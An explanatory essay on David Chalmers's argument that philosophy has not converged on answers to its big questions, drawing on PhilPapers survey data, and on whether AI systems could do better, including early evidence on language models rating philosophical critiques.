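# David Chalmers on why philosophy does not make more progress, and whether AI could change that

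## Chalmers's argument that philosophy does not converge on the truth

David Chalmers is an Australian philosopher at New York University, best known for his work on consciousness. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014, in print 2015), he asks why philosophers still disagree about the main questions in their field when physicists and mathematicians have settled so many of theirs. Near the end, he asks whether humans can answer such questions at all, and suggests that if we can't, enhanced humans or machines more intelligent than us might. He was writing about hypothetical beings, but the question now applies to existing machines, because language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text) can write philosophical arguments and prove mathematical theorems.

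### Three questions and a thesis

Chalmers separates three questions: whether philosophy makes progress, whether it makes as much as science does, and, if not, why not. He thinks the answer to the first is obviously yes. Dietrich (2011) argues in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy* that philosophy has made none. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university, where he faints at a physics lecture but finds a metaphysics class so familiar that he corrects the professor. But that familiarity shows only that the topics have lasted, and people can learn a good deal about a topic without exhausting it. Chalmers sets this dispute aside and focuses on the other two questions.

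Chalmers's central thesis concerns philosophy's big questions, on which he thinks "there has not been large collective convergence to the truth." A field's big questions at a given time are the ones its members would count as big at that time. His examples are how mind relates to body, how we know about the external world, what the fundamental principles of morality are, whether there is a god and whether we have free will. Collective convergence on an answer is the increase in the whole community's agreement on that answer over a period. The thesis concerns the questions that were big at the start of the period. Today's big questions would be a poor test because disagreement is part of what makes a question big.

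Chalmers counts convergence in philosophy as "large" only if it matches convergence on the big questions of the hard sciences over the same years. By the hard sciences he means mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. He sets aside the social and cognitive sciences because they have arguably converged less. Philosophers could therefore agree much more than they did in 1809 and his thesis could still be true. He specifies convergence "to the truth" because a community can also converge on a mistake.

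All this needs some way to put a number on agreement. Chalmers does not insist on one, but he suggests Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic for agreement within a group:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means that everyone agrees, and a score of 0 means that people agree no more than they would by chance. A simplified example, not Chalmers's own, is a yes/no question for which chance means an even split, so that two people picked at random would disagree half the time. If 60% of the community answers yes, a random pair disagrees with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and the score is 1 − 0.48/0.5 = 0.04. The score is 0.36 if 80% answers yes, about 0.34 at 79%, and 0.96 at 99%. A rise from 79% to 99% therefore adds nearly twice as much to the score as a rise from 60% to 80%, though both are gains of twenty points.

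Chalmers intends that bias. In a note to the preprint, he says a shift from 79% to 99% should count as greater convergence than one from 40% to 60%. Plain alpha would give the second shift no credit, because a community split 40–60 is as divided as one split 60–40. He therefore asks for a variant that tracks agreement with one particular answer, and he suggests squaring the score, which would favor near-unanimity still more. Agreement among mathematicians reaches almost 100% once they accept a proof, so a measure that gives extra weight to the last few points will put them further ahead of philosophers than a plain count of changed minds would.

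### The evidence for the thesis

The argument has two premises. The empirical premise is that philosophers have not converged to a large degree on the big questions, whatever the true answers are. The bridging premise is that if they have not converged to a large degree, then they have not converged to a large degree on the truth. The bridging premise is not a tautology, because "large" is defined by comparison with the sciences. If scientists had converged strongly on falsehoods while philosophers had moved slightly toward truths, philosophers would have converged less than scientists overall but more on the truth. Chalmers answers that the views scientists agree on are at least as likely to be true as the views philosophers agree on. He responds to the worry that most scientific theories turn out to be false by saying that the questions can be posed as choices between a few broad options.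 Scientists can then be right about the broad class of theory even if the details later prove wrong.

The argument depends mostly on its empirical premise, for which Chalmers had his own data. In 2009 he and David Bourget, a philosopher at Western University in Canada, ran the PhilPapers Survey. They asked about 2,000 members of 99 leading departments in North America, Europe and Australasia, most of them analytic, thirty questions with two to four options each. About 47% replied. Respondents could accept an option, lean toward it, or give another answer, such as that the question was unclear or that there was no fact of the matter.

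The view that there is an external world and we can know about it drew 82% of respondents, and no other view passed 80%. Three others passed 70%: that some knowledge is a priori (independent of experience), that there is no god, and that scientific realism is true. The leading view had less than 60% on 23 of the thirty questions. Physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, led its denial by 57% to 27%. In normative ethics, which asks what makes acts right, deontology (duties and rules) had 26%, consequentialism (outcomes) 24% and virtue ethics (character) 18%. Chalmers picks out eight of the thirty as clear examples of big questions from the past, and of these only the questions about god and the external world had an answer that passed 60%. The result on the external world overstates convergence a little, since the harder question has always been how we know about it.

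A single survey, however, measures agreement at only one date, while Chalmers's thesis is about how agreement grows. He acknowledges that a proper test would need the same survey from 1909 and 1809, and matching surveys of mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. He predicts what these surveys would show but doesn't have them, so he compares two lists of problems as a partial substitute. The first is the 23 open problems that the mathematician David Hilbert set out in 1900. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved seven, though that count dates from before AI systems began to prove well-known conjectures. The second is the set of problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of these, and have come close on almost none.

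The contrast is vivid, though the two lists had different purposes. Hilbert was choosing targets for research, while Russell was introducing general readers to questions that had already resisted two thousand years of work. That alone would lead us to expect some difference, but it is hard to believe it explains why ten of Hilbert's problems have been solved and none of Russell's.

The second PhilPapers Survey, which Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report, supplies a little of the missing history. In 2020 they widened the survey to 100 questions and a larger population, of whom 1,785 completed it. For comparison with 2009 they used only the 648 respondents from a group of 100 similar departments. Here are the leading answers to Chalmers's eight big questions, in percent of respondents who chose that answer alone:

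| Question | Leading answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External world | Non-skeptical realism | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| God | Atheism | 72.8 | 74.2 |
| Free will | Compatible with determinism | 59.1 | 62.8 |
| Mind | Physicalism | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Meta-ethics | Moral realism | 56.4 | 59.9 |
| Metaphilosophy | Naturalism | 49.8 | 43.2 |
| Source of knowledge | Empiricism | 35.0 | 33.0 |
| Normative ethics | Deontology | 25.9 | 22.5 |

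Five answers gained and three lost, and none gained as much as four points. The losses are partly an artifact of the 2020 form, which made it easier to endorse several answers at once. Bourget and Chalmers correct for this with a figure they call swing, which measures how an answer moved relative to its rivals. The swing against naturalism is only 1.7 points. The largest swing on any question, 7.5 points, was against the view that the standards for saying someone "knows" something are the same in every context, and hardly anyone would call that a big question. Among people who answered both surveys, most swings were under two points, so individual philosophers seldom changed their minds. Eleven years is a short time for testing a thesis about centuries. A steady shift of three or four points a decade in one direction would add up to a large change by 2120, and two surveys are not enough to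 distinguish such a trend from noise.

A growing majority is not always a sign of truth, either. Chalmers counts the long movement toward atheism as the clearest case of major convergence on a big question. But among respondents who picked one of the listed answers, Bourget and Chalmers found that 78% of philosophers of religion chose theism, compared with 17% of everyone else. They do not know whether studying the subject leads people to believe in God or whether believers are more likely to study it. Either way, a theist will see the movement toward atheism as a movement away from the truth.

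The most popular objection to the thesis is that philosophers do solve problems but don't get credit for it, because a family of questions stops counting as philosophy once people find a reliable way to answer it. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics all began as parts of philosophy. Chalmers has two replies. First, if we start with the big questions of 1809 or 1909, after physics had separated from philosophy, the fields that separated later have settled too few of them to close the gap. Second, saying that philosophy looks unsuccessful because its successes now belong to other fields accepts the thesis and offers an explanation of it. He made the same point more sharply in The Philosophers' Magazine's interview *David Chalmers argument junkie*, where he said that spinning off new fields is a kind of progress, but one still wants to know why the remaining questions are so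 hard.

Other critics might object that scientists also disagree on big questions, such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics or the origin of life. Chalmers grants these examples, but his thesis requires only that philosophers converge on a smaller proportion of their big questions than scientists do. The interpretation of quantum mechanics is also itself a philosophical question, so it hardly helps the critics.

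### Progress of other kinds

When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers in their 2020 survey whether there is any philosophical progress, 41.7% said a lot, 46.6% a little and 3.8% none. These answers do not count against Chalmers's thesis, since someone can believe that philosophy has made a lot of progress and still think that science has made more.

Chalmers denies that philosophers as a group have come to agree on true answers to their big questions to the degree that scientists have, but he accepts several other kinds of progress. He thinks there has been some convergence. If one assumes optimistically that the trends run toward the truth, perhaps 10–20% more philosophers held true views on the big questions of 1809 in 2009 than in 1809. An individual or a school may also have arrived at the truth without convincing everyone else. Philosophers agree on plenty of smaller points, especially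 that some specific theory is wrong or that one view commits its holder to another. They have also found new positions, better arguments and new methods, and they understand the reasons for and against each view much better.

Chalmers lists many forms of philosophical progress but treats convergence to the truth as primary. In *What Is Philosophical Progress?*, Dellsén, Firing and colleagues object that he never spells out in what sense it is primary. They also think that a plain list of forms gives no way to compare amounts of progress. If philosophers devised new methods in one period and applied a new theory in another, the list gives no way to tell which period saw more progress. They propose a single standard, by which philosophers make progress when they put people in a position to understand more, that is, to represent more accurately or more fully how things depend on one another.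 New distinctions and counterexamples then count as progress to the extent that they help with that.

Chalmers had anticipated part of this. He calls himself a pluralist about progress and says that truth is one value among several. He gives it a certain priority because most philosophers, or at least most analytic ones, put forward theses as true and argue for them, and because many came to the subject wanting answers. To say now that understanding was the aim all along seems to him to lower the goal. Convergence also matters for collective knowledge. One person may know something that her peers deny, but a community whose experts are split cannot be said to know the answer collectively. This seems enough to show that convergence is worth having and measuring. It does not give him a way to add up the different kinds of progress, so it does not justify the stronger conclusion that philosophy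 makes less progress than science all things considered. Dellsén and colleagues acknowledge that he was not aiming for a full theory of progress.

Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, doubts that agreement is desirable. She imagines a large, long-lived and busy community of philosophers who broadly agree on what we can know and how we should live, and quarrel only over details. Helton finds it natural to suspect that something has gone wrong there, but not in a community that never stops disagreeing. She concludes that either communities that converge are defective in some respect, or our present methods are so crude that no amount of work with them could produce philosophical knowledge. But her example leaves open how the agreement came about, which surely matters. If the philosophers had once been divided and then met an argument they could not resist, their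 agreement would look much less like dogma. Chalmers next considers whether philosophers ever have such arguments, and his answer is fairly close to Helton's second alternative.

### Why arguments do not settle the big questions

Mathematicians use proof, and natural scientists use observation and experiment, to get from premises that nearly everyone accepts to strong and often surprising conclusions. Philosophers rely on argument, which seldom does this. Chalmers calls a premise a consensus premise if the community thinks it can't be denied, or can't be denied without serious drawbacks, and he calls an argument decisive if it uses only consensus premises and inferences. Both notions are sociological because they depend on what philosophers accept, so a decisive argument could in principle have a false conclusion.

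Premise deniability arises when a philosopher argues for a positive answer to a big question. Undeniable materials, such as axioms, experimental results and a few very firm intuitions, are not enough to establish the answer, so she adds a further premise. Her opponent is already sure the conclusion is false, so he reasons backward to find a premise to reject. This may commit him to something odd, but rarely to anything as bad as denying an axiom or a well-replicated experiment. He keeps his view in a more careful form, and the argument begins again over the new version.

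The debate over mind and body is a good example. Physicists have strong evidence that physical events have entirely physical causes, which is a serious challenge to interactionist dualism, the view that a non-physical mind affects matter. Some dualists deny that the evidence covers what happens in brains. Others accept that the mind doesn't affect matter but remain dualists. Even if everyone rejected interactionism, the question of what the mind is would remain open.

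Philosophers agree more on negative results, and Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper is the standard example. Many philosophers had held that knowledge is justified true belief. Gettier described a man, Smith, who has excellent evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His belief is justified but true only by luck, and most people will not call it knowledge. One such case is enough to refute the theory, because the theory was about all cases. The argument needs no bridging premise beyond the judgment about Smith, which is hard to give up.

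A positive theory of knowledge is harder to establish, because it has to fit every case, including those on which judgments differ, and beat every rival that fits them about as well. The 2020 figures support this: 32.2% of those who answered favored some other analysis of knowledge, and 30.6% thought there is no analysis. But Bourget and Chalmers also found that 23.6% still accepted or leaned toward justified true belief, though epistemologists were somewhat less inclined to do so. If a supposedly decisive argument against that view leaves this many philosophers unconvinced after more than half a century, decisive arguments are even rarer than Chalmers supposed.

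In an informal internet survey, Chalmers asked philosophers for more arguments that nearly everyone regards as having established their conclusions. The great majority of their suggestions were arguments against some fairly specific view. The few arguments for a positive view included Descartes's proof of his own existence, which hardly answers a big question. Another was Hilary Putnam's argument that what our words and thoughts mean depends partly on our surroundings, but the view it supports had 51% support in the 2009 survey.

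Scientists can also, in principle, always rescue a theory from bad data by adjusting some background assumption, but in practice they treat many such rescues as untenable and abandon the theory. Philosophers share fewer inferences strong enough to rule out a view. New methods have not changed this much. Formal logic, experiments on people's intuitions and findings from neuroscience give philosophers firmer starting points or reasons for doubt, but getting from there to an answer to a big question usually requires a premise about as controversial as the conclusion.

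An argument can still be good when people can deny one of its premises. The premise may be true, some people may know that it is, and an undecided listener may be right to be persuaded by it. In Chalmers's experience, arguments do persuade people whose commitments are weak. He suspects that he and Andy Clark convinced more philosophers of the extended mind, the idea that a notebook or a phone can be part of someone's mind, than he convinced with his arguments against physicalism. In the 2020 survey, 51.3% of those who answered supported the extended mind.

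### Seven deeper explanations

Premise deniability is a fairly shallow explanation because it leaves open why shared premises are so weak on these questions in particular. Chalmers considers seven explanations for that weakness. He thinks each may be partly right, but that even together they don't fully explain it.

One explanation for the lack of convergence is that solved questions leave philosophy for new sciences. This explains why whatever we call philosophy at a given time will show little agreement, but not why the mind–body problem has remained unsolved. Psychology is now a separate science, and psychologists have not settled it either. Another proposal is anti-realism, the view that there is no truth to converge on. Chalmers has some sympathy with this view about ethics and parts of ontology (the study of what exists). But few people would want to be anti-realists about all of philosophy,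 and the view would still leave the dispute over whether moral realism is true unexplained. A third proposal is that the parties use the same words in different senses. Chalmers has argued elsewhere that this happens often, for instance in debates about free will. But once the parties clear up the words, they commonly find that they still disagree, and this explanation is not plausible for the most basic questions.

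Philosophical claims are far from any data, which might explain the lack of convergence, but so are claims about the distant past and the very small, and most of mathematics. One could reply that mathematicians can use axioms and intuitions as data, but then why philosophers lack anything comparable still needs explaining, and that is the original question.

The remaining three explanations are about people. The first is that philosophers are influenced by their careers, teachers and attachments, and perhaps that their profession rewards dissent more than others do. Most of this is true of scientists too, and Chalmers finds it hard to believe that it accounts for the difference between the human genome project and the mind–body problem. The second is that human minds may have some flaw that keeps them from recognizing philosophical truth. Chalmers thinks some such flaw must be part of the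 explanation if ideal reasoners would agree, but the suggestion explains nothing until someone says what the flaw is and why it affects philosophy in particular. The third, an evolutionary version of the second, is that our ancestors gained nothing from being good at philosophy. But they presumably gained nothing from being good at abstract mathematics either, yet we can do it.

Chalmers thinks the missing explanation has two parts, which he compares to a lock and a key. One part would identify what is distinctive about philosophical questions, and the other would identify what in human psychology or society makes people so poorly suited to answering them. He mentions the possibility that the questions are hard for any reasoner, but he sees no clear reason to expect that and finds the human-centered explanation more plausible. If he is right, the difficulty comes at least partly from humans,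 and a different sort of mind might not share it.

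## Whether more intelligent minds could answer the big questions

In the last section of *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers asks whether philosophers might eventually converge on the truth. He first considers whether even an ideal reasoner, an imagined thinker with unlimited memory, time and intelligence who never makes mistakes in reasoning, could know the answers to the big questions. He thinks such a reasoner could, because of a claim he defended in his 2012 book *Constructing the World*.

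### The scrutability thesis

Chalmers's scrutability thesis is that the fundamental empirical truths, which are about the most basic natural properties and laws, entail all other truths a priori. This means that an ideal reasoner who knew the fundamental truths could work out all the others by reasoning alone. For example, she could work out that a certain lake contains water. She could also work out whether we have free will and what makes acts right, if those questions have answers.

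The thesis does not require the fundamental truths to be physical. In *On the Problem of Consciousness and the Nature of Philosophy*, a 2013 interview with the Norwegian philosophy journal *Filosofisk supplement*, Chalmers says he takes consciousness to be fundamental. The reasoner's starting truths would then include truths about consciousness.

Chalmers doesn't argue for the thesis in the paper, and he accepts that people can deny it. A critic might hold that no set of empirical facts, however complete, entails that suffering is bad. One could respond by adding basic principles about value and existence to what the reasoner is given, but then she might have no way to discover those principles for herself. Chalmers concludes that if philosophical truths don't follow from some suitable starting set, we should not expect even a community of ideal reasoners to converge on them.

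If the thesis is true, a community can still fall short in four ways. There may be no truth to find, as anti-realists believe about some subjects. The parties may each know a truth but not notice that they agree, because they use words differently. They may lack a relevant empirical fact, or they may reason imperfectly.

Greater intelligence directly helps only when a question is unanswered because our reasoning is imperfect. If a question has no answer, a good reasoner might be able to show that, but can't find one. People in a verbal dispute need to clarify their terms, which often takes only ordinary care. Missing facts have to come from observation, and a brilliant astronomer without a telescope still won't know how many moons Jupiter has. Intelligence may help indirectly in these last two cases, by making people quicker to notice an ambiguity or design an experiment. Chalmers suspects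 that an ideal reasoner could answer many of the hardest philosophical questions, even though we cannot, or cannot yet.

### Whether humans fall below the level needed

Chalmers discusses two philosophers, Peter van Inwagen and Colin McGinn, who think humans will probably never answer these questions. In *Metaphysics*, van Inwagen (2009) asks us to pretend that IQ measures the abilities that matter for metaphysics, the study of the most general features of reality. A species with an average IQ of 60 clearly couldn't solve its problems, and a species with an average of 160 would be better placed than we are. He sees no reason why the average needed to solve them should be 90 or 95, just under our own average of 100, when it could as easily be 130, 170 or 250. He concludes that we should not be surprised if we can't explain why there is anything at all, or how thought and feeling are possible.

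Chalmers restates this as an argument about probabilities. We are unlikely to be far above the level of intelligence needed to answer the big questions, since we would then have made more progress. It would also be a coincidence if we were only just at that level, so we are probably below it.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that before considering the history of philosophy we give a 45% chance that the level of intelligence needed is far below ours, a 10% chance that it is just within our reach, and a 45% chance that it is above ours. The lack of progress rules out the first possibility. The other two had a combined probability of 55%, so the chance that the level needed is above ours rises to 45/55, or about 82%.

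Chalmers's reply amounts to saying that 10% is too low. Humans are only just capable of doing science and mathematics well, yet we have turned out to be able to answer a vast range of questions in both. We may therefore be at a special threshold, where a very wide range of questions becomes answerable over time. If we start instead with 30% for far below, 35% for just within reach and 35% for above us, ruling out "far below" leaves even odds (35/70) that the questions are within reach. That fits his limited conclusion that philosophical questions are not obviously more likely to lie outside this range than inside it.

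Even odds may slightly overstate humans' chances, because the lack of progress also counts somewhat against "just within reach." If we could only just answer the big questions, we might have answered a few of them by now. Suppose there was a 50% chance of so little progress if the answers are just within reach, and near certainty if they are above us. The 35 points for "just within reach" then shrink to 17.5, and the probability that the level is above us rises to two thirds. But people argued for more than two thousand years about whether matter is made of atoms before physicists settled it, so a long wait is weak evidence that we can't answer a question.

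In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn (1993) mainly argues that humans have the wrong mental equipment, although Chalmers groups him with van Inwagen as someone who thinks we are not smart enough. McGinn distinguishes problems, which a given kind of creature can in principle solve, from mysteries, which concern equally ordinary parts of nature but which that creature cannot understand. He imagines beings who cannot form the idea of empty space inside a solid object. They would be deeply puzzled that objects can be compressed or divided, although simple atomic theory explains both. McGinn suggests that we are in the same position with consciousness, the self, meaning, free will and knowledge. He treats ethics and politics separately, as disputes that no scientific theory could settle.

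McGinn thinks that differently built beings might have solved philosophy early in their history and then struggled with physics. If he is right, a machine could be far better than us at mathematics and no better at philosophy, because the two would draw on different abilities. Van Inwagen's single scale doesn't allow for this. A machine that learned to think largely from human writing might also share our blind spots, even if it worked much faster.

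McGinn admits his evidence is indirect. He predicts that in a million years philosophers will still disagree about the same questions in roughly the same proportions, and argues that anyone who finds this plausible should accept his explanation now. But an optimist would reject the prediction, so the argument will mostly persuade people who are already pessimistic. McGinn also accepts it's rational to keep working on these questions, since he might be wrong.

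### What Chalmers says about AI

Chalmers discusses AI in only a few sentences of the paper, and only for the case where humans are unable to answer the big questions. In that case, he writes, we could make ourselves more intelligent through cognitive enhancement or extension, or we could build artificial beings more intelligent than us, who could build beings more intelligent than themselves, and so on. This intelligence explosion "might lead to creatures who could finally answer the big philosophical questions." He gives no probability or date, and he does not argue that more intelligence would be enough.

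If humans are capable of answering the big questions, Chalmers thinks we may do so without radical enhancement, though we might need new methods, more discipline and a conceptual revolution or two. He sees no strong reason to believe either that we can answer them or that we can't, and he points out that this is itself a big question. He advises philosophers to assume that we can and to carry on doing philosophy as well as possible.

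He was just as cautious in 2013, when Filosofisk supplement asked whether machines that are better at philosophy were his best bet for progress. He said no, and that he was only raising a possibility. He expected serious disagreement to continue at least in the short to medium term. Asked whether such machines could explain their answers to us, Chalmers said that if they were brilliant enough they could make an explanation convincing to human brains, but that they could probably make the opposite conclusion equally convincing. If he is right, machines could get philosophers to agree without giving us any more reason to think that what they agreed on was true.

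### Reasons to expect machines to do better

Other writers have since argued that advanced AI would do better than humans. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Bostrom's point is that even these philosophers may be barely able to do philosophy. Many moral disagreements also come partly from disagreements about facts, or from mistakes that people would acknowledge if someone pointed them out. More capable reasoners should disagree less about facts and make fewer of these mistakes.

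In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives three further reasons for optimism. The first is that philosophy needs few experiments, so machines that could do it well might make progress quickly, without waiting for laboratory results. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that this does not show machines will be able to do philosophy well.

The more important argument starts from what humans already know. We know many things that nobody can check directly. For example, we know that stars continue to exist after they pass beyond the observable universe, and that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. Evolution gave our ancestors a general capacity to reason, and some philosophical knowledge came with it, even though it did not select them for philosophical ability. People who set out to build machines that think clearly should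 be able to do at least as well.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks knowledge always requires verification. It is weaker support for the idea that machines could settle the big questions, because most of the examples are either things almost everyone believes or rejections of specific theories such as logical positivism, and philosophers already agree fairly well on claims like these. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability and memory loss, but philosophers are still divided over it.

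A machine might also lack something humans rely on. Perhaps only a conscious being can understand consciousness, and only one that has felt pain can see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AI systems will pick up many human intuitions from the text they learn from, and that if consciousness turns out to be necessary, people should build conscious machines. The second suggestion assumes we would know how to build them, which would already require considerable progress on the mind–body problem.

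The remaining reason is that AI labor will be plentiful, so huge numbers of AI systems could look for ways to make AI better at philosophy. But Bentham's Bulldog notes that they might need to be able to answer unverifiable questions first. The blogger gives about a 60% chance that we could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026), a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, makes a case for AI's usefulness that does not depend on superhuman intelligence. He argues that philosophical questions depend on one another across fields, so someone working on a question in metaphysics may first need to settle issues about meaning, knowledge or physics. AI systems can search all these literatures, translate published theories into formal terms and look for counterexamples on a scale that no human could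 match. He expects the best results in areas that allow some checking, such as decision theory and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief). In October 2026 he acknowledged that there were no well-documented cases of AI systems solving philosophical problems.

Finding counterexamples faster might not settle much, however, since a counterexample like Gettier's usually refutes only one version of a view.

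Tracing connections between fields could do more than this. Philosophers can usually reject a premise without much difficulty, but they tend to consider only the problems this creates within their own specialty. A dualist might avoid an objection by making an assumption about causation that creates serious problems in the philosophy of physics, and perhaps nobody has worked through both. If AI systems could track such problems across the whole subject, some replies that now look easy to defend would turn out to be much harder to defend. This seems to be the best reason to think that scale alone could help with the big questions.

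### Better reasoning from different starting points

The main reason for doubt is that better reasoning may only make each thinker more consistent. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that someone who starts with mistaken intuitions could remove every contradiction from their views and still be wrong. An ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well yet never agree.

Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy person for his organs. A utilitarian believes we should do whatever produces the most well-being, so she concludes that the surgeon should kill if that would produce the most. A Kantian is certain that the killing is wrong, so he rejects her principle. Both can see that the principle conflicts with the judgment about the case, but they can't settle which to give up by logic alone. More intelligence would help them spell out the conflict and find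 every consequence of each choice, but it would also help each of them defend the choice they had already made. So minds at any level of intelligence might still be able to deny each other's premises.

Forethought develops this objection for ethics. Two people who both come to accept classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize happiness minus suffering, would still have to decide exactly what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what sorts of brains or other physical systems produce them most efficiently. If there are no objective moral facts, it's hard to see why people with different intuitions and ways of reflecting would give the same answers. Today's moral agreement is little reason to expect that they would. Two people who each walk ten meters from the same spot will be close together, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. More reflection could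 therefore increase disagreement. Forethought grants that people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs if moral realism is true, and its argument does not obviously apply to questions such as whether the mind is physical.

Even some people who expect AI to become very good at philosophy share this doubt. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, expects sufficiently advanced systems to be capable of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. But he suspects that some of this philosophy, especially in ethics, depends on particular human ways of reflecting. For example, there may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to the use of pigs in medical experiments. If so, other kinds of rational beings might agree with us about mathematics but not about these experiments.

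Bentham's Bulldog answers that anyone competent enough in biology can see that the theory of evolution is true, and that someone competent enough in philosophy might likewise see that a moral theory is true. Machines might also avoid human errors, such as ignoring the scale of a problem because we can't picture large numbers. However, biologists who start with the wrong idea can use fossils and genes to correct it, and it is unclear what moral philosophers could use. Mathematicians are a more encouraging comparison because they reach agreement without observation, but they start from shared axioms, which philosophers seem to lack.

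### Thinking for oneself

Some philosophers think that people who hope to get answers from machines misunderstand what philosophy is for. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman argues that philosophy is much closer to literature than to science. He thinks it will never produce a "pile of truths," and that it matters where the ideas come from because a philosopher's work partly expresses her own history, outlook and voice. He adds that beauty, obligation and virtue involve human feelings that AI systems do not have.

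In the discussion that followed Kaufman's piece, the philosopher David Wallace asked what makes Daniel Dennett's book on free will, *Elbow Room*, valuable. If the value is mostly in the process that led Dennett to write it, AI can't do philosophy. If it is mostly in what readers get from the book, whether AI can do philosophy depends on whether it can write something as good. Another participant observed that a writer and a reader could reasonably give different answers.

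Someone who accepts a machine's conclusion about how to live without understanding the reasons for it misses much of what people want from philosophy. This is a reason not to let machines do all our thinking, but it doesn't settle whether they could find the answers. People can want to know whether they have free will as well as to think about the question themselves.

### The source of the disagreement

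Optimists and doubters can agree that machines may come to reason much better than we do. The main question is whether philosophers disagree because they reason badly or because they have different starting points. If the cause is bad reasoning, more intelligent minds should come to agree even if they begin with opposing views. If the cause is different starting points, these minds will state each position better and agree about what it implies, but they will not agree about which position is true. Strohmaier thinks AI would still be useful in that case, because it could show which positions people can hold consistently after considering all the arguments.

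The scrutability thesis doesn't settle whether more intelligent minds could answer the big questions. If it is true, an ideal reasoner who knew all the fundamental facts could see that a false philosophical premise is false, so anyone who knows those facts and still accepts the premise must be reasoning imperfectly. But a machine could have much more memory, speed and logical skill than we do and still lack whatever it takes to recognize a bad premise.

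The available evidence comes from human philosophers. According to *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, the most able philosophers disagree about the big questions roughly as much as the rest of the profession. If weak reasoning were the main obstacle, we might expect the most able to agree at least slightly more. But the range of human ability may be too narrow for the difference to show, and Chalmers thinks human reasoners are too far from ideal for their disagreements to show whether an argument would convince ideal reasoners. Agreement among minds well beyond the human range would be much stronger evidence, provided that they started from opposing views and had not simply learned the same opinions from the same texts.

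## How well AI systems do philosophy so far, and what Chalmers says about it

Chalmers was speculating when he suggested that machines might do better at philosophy than we do, but philosophers can now test real systems. They need to distinguish whether a system can write and judge arguments well, answer open questions correctly, and get philosophers to agree, since it could do the first without the second, or the second without the third. There is a fair amount of evidence that language models can write and judge arguments well, but hardly any that they have answered open philosophical questions or brought philosophers closer to agreement.

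### Chalmers on language models as philosophers

In his 2023 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association's Eastern Division, *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers argued that a being with no senses could still think. He was responding to people who hold that language models can't think because they have never seen or touched anything. If he is right, a model's lack of senses does not by itself rule out its thinking or doing philosophy, though his argument doesn't show that models can think. The address is about thought in general, and whether models are conscious is a separate question.

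In a *Q&A* with Washington University in St. Louis from about 2024, Chalmers said he puts a few favorite philosophical questions to language models to see how they are improving. One is whether the difference between a difference in degree and a difference in kind is itself a difference in degree or in kind. He said GPT-3's answer, about four years earlier, "wasn't bad, but it wasn't great." He found the latest models' answers impressive, and much better than many professional philosophers might manage. His one concern was that his earlier conversations with the models might have ended up in their training data. He also occasionally tries out research ideas on ChatGPT, which he compares to a smart student who makes a good sounding board.

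This is one expert's impression of answers to one question. Chalmers was judging the quality of the answers, and he did not predict in either the interview or the address that AI will settle the big questions. He has since agreed to help judge a competition for philosophy essays written by AI, which will give him much more evidence.

### Judging arguments

Researchers can't grade a model's answer to the question of whether we have free will, because there is no agreed answer to compare it with. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, instead test whether models can recognize a good objection. They assume that people who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is relevant, accurate and damaging.

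They collected 442 statements of positions on topics such as ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and AI safety, along with 951 critiques of those positions. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people produced 1,458 ratings in total, scoring each critique from 0 to 1 on several features, including how central the point it attacks is to the position, how much damage the critique does, and whether its claims are correct. They also gave each critique an overall score.

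One of the positions is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is," which many philosophers think is impossible. It borrows its characters from P. G. Wodehouse:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

Three raters gave overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 to the critique that premise 1 already contains an "ought." Premise 1 is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it could be true even if Bertie had no obligation to marry anyone. The same raters gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to a critique of premise 2. If all her beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim.

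Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. In its written assessment, it noted that premise 1 describes a belief, but still concluded that the premise "smuggles in" a moral claim. Cooper and colleagues regard this as a typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict after little reasoning. They found that worked examples made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

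For their main ranking, they compared each model's overall scores with Emery Cooper's, using every pair of critiques of the same position. A model loses nothing on a pair if it puts the two critiques in the same order as she does. If it gets the order wrong, it loses the difference between her two scores:

loss on a position = sum of her score differences for wrongly ordered pairs ÷ number of pairs

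The final figure is the average over all positions. In the Aunt Dahlia example, Cooper gave the bad critique 0 and the good one 1. A model that gave them 0.9 and 0.8 would lose a full point on that pair, while one that gave them 0.9 and 0.95 would lose nothing, even though it also rated the bad critique far too highly. The researchers therefore also used a second measure, which penalizes errors in the individual scores.

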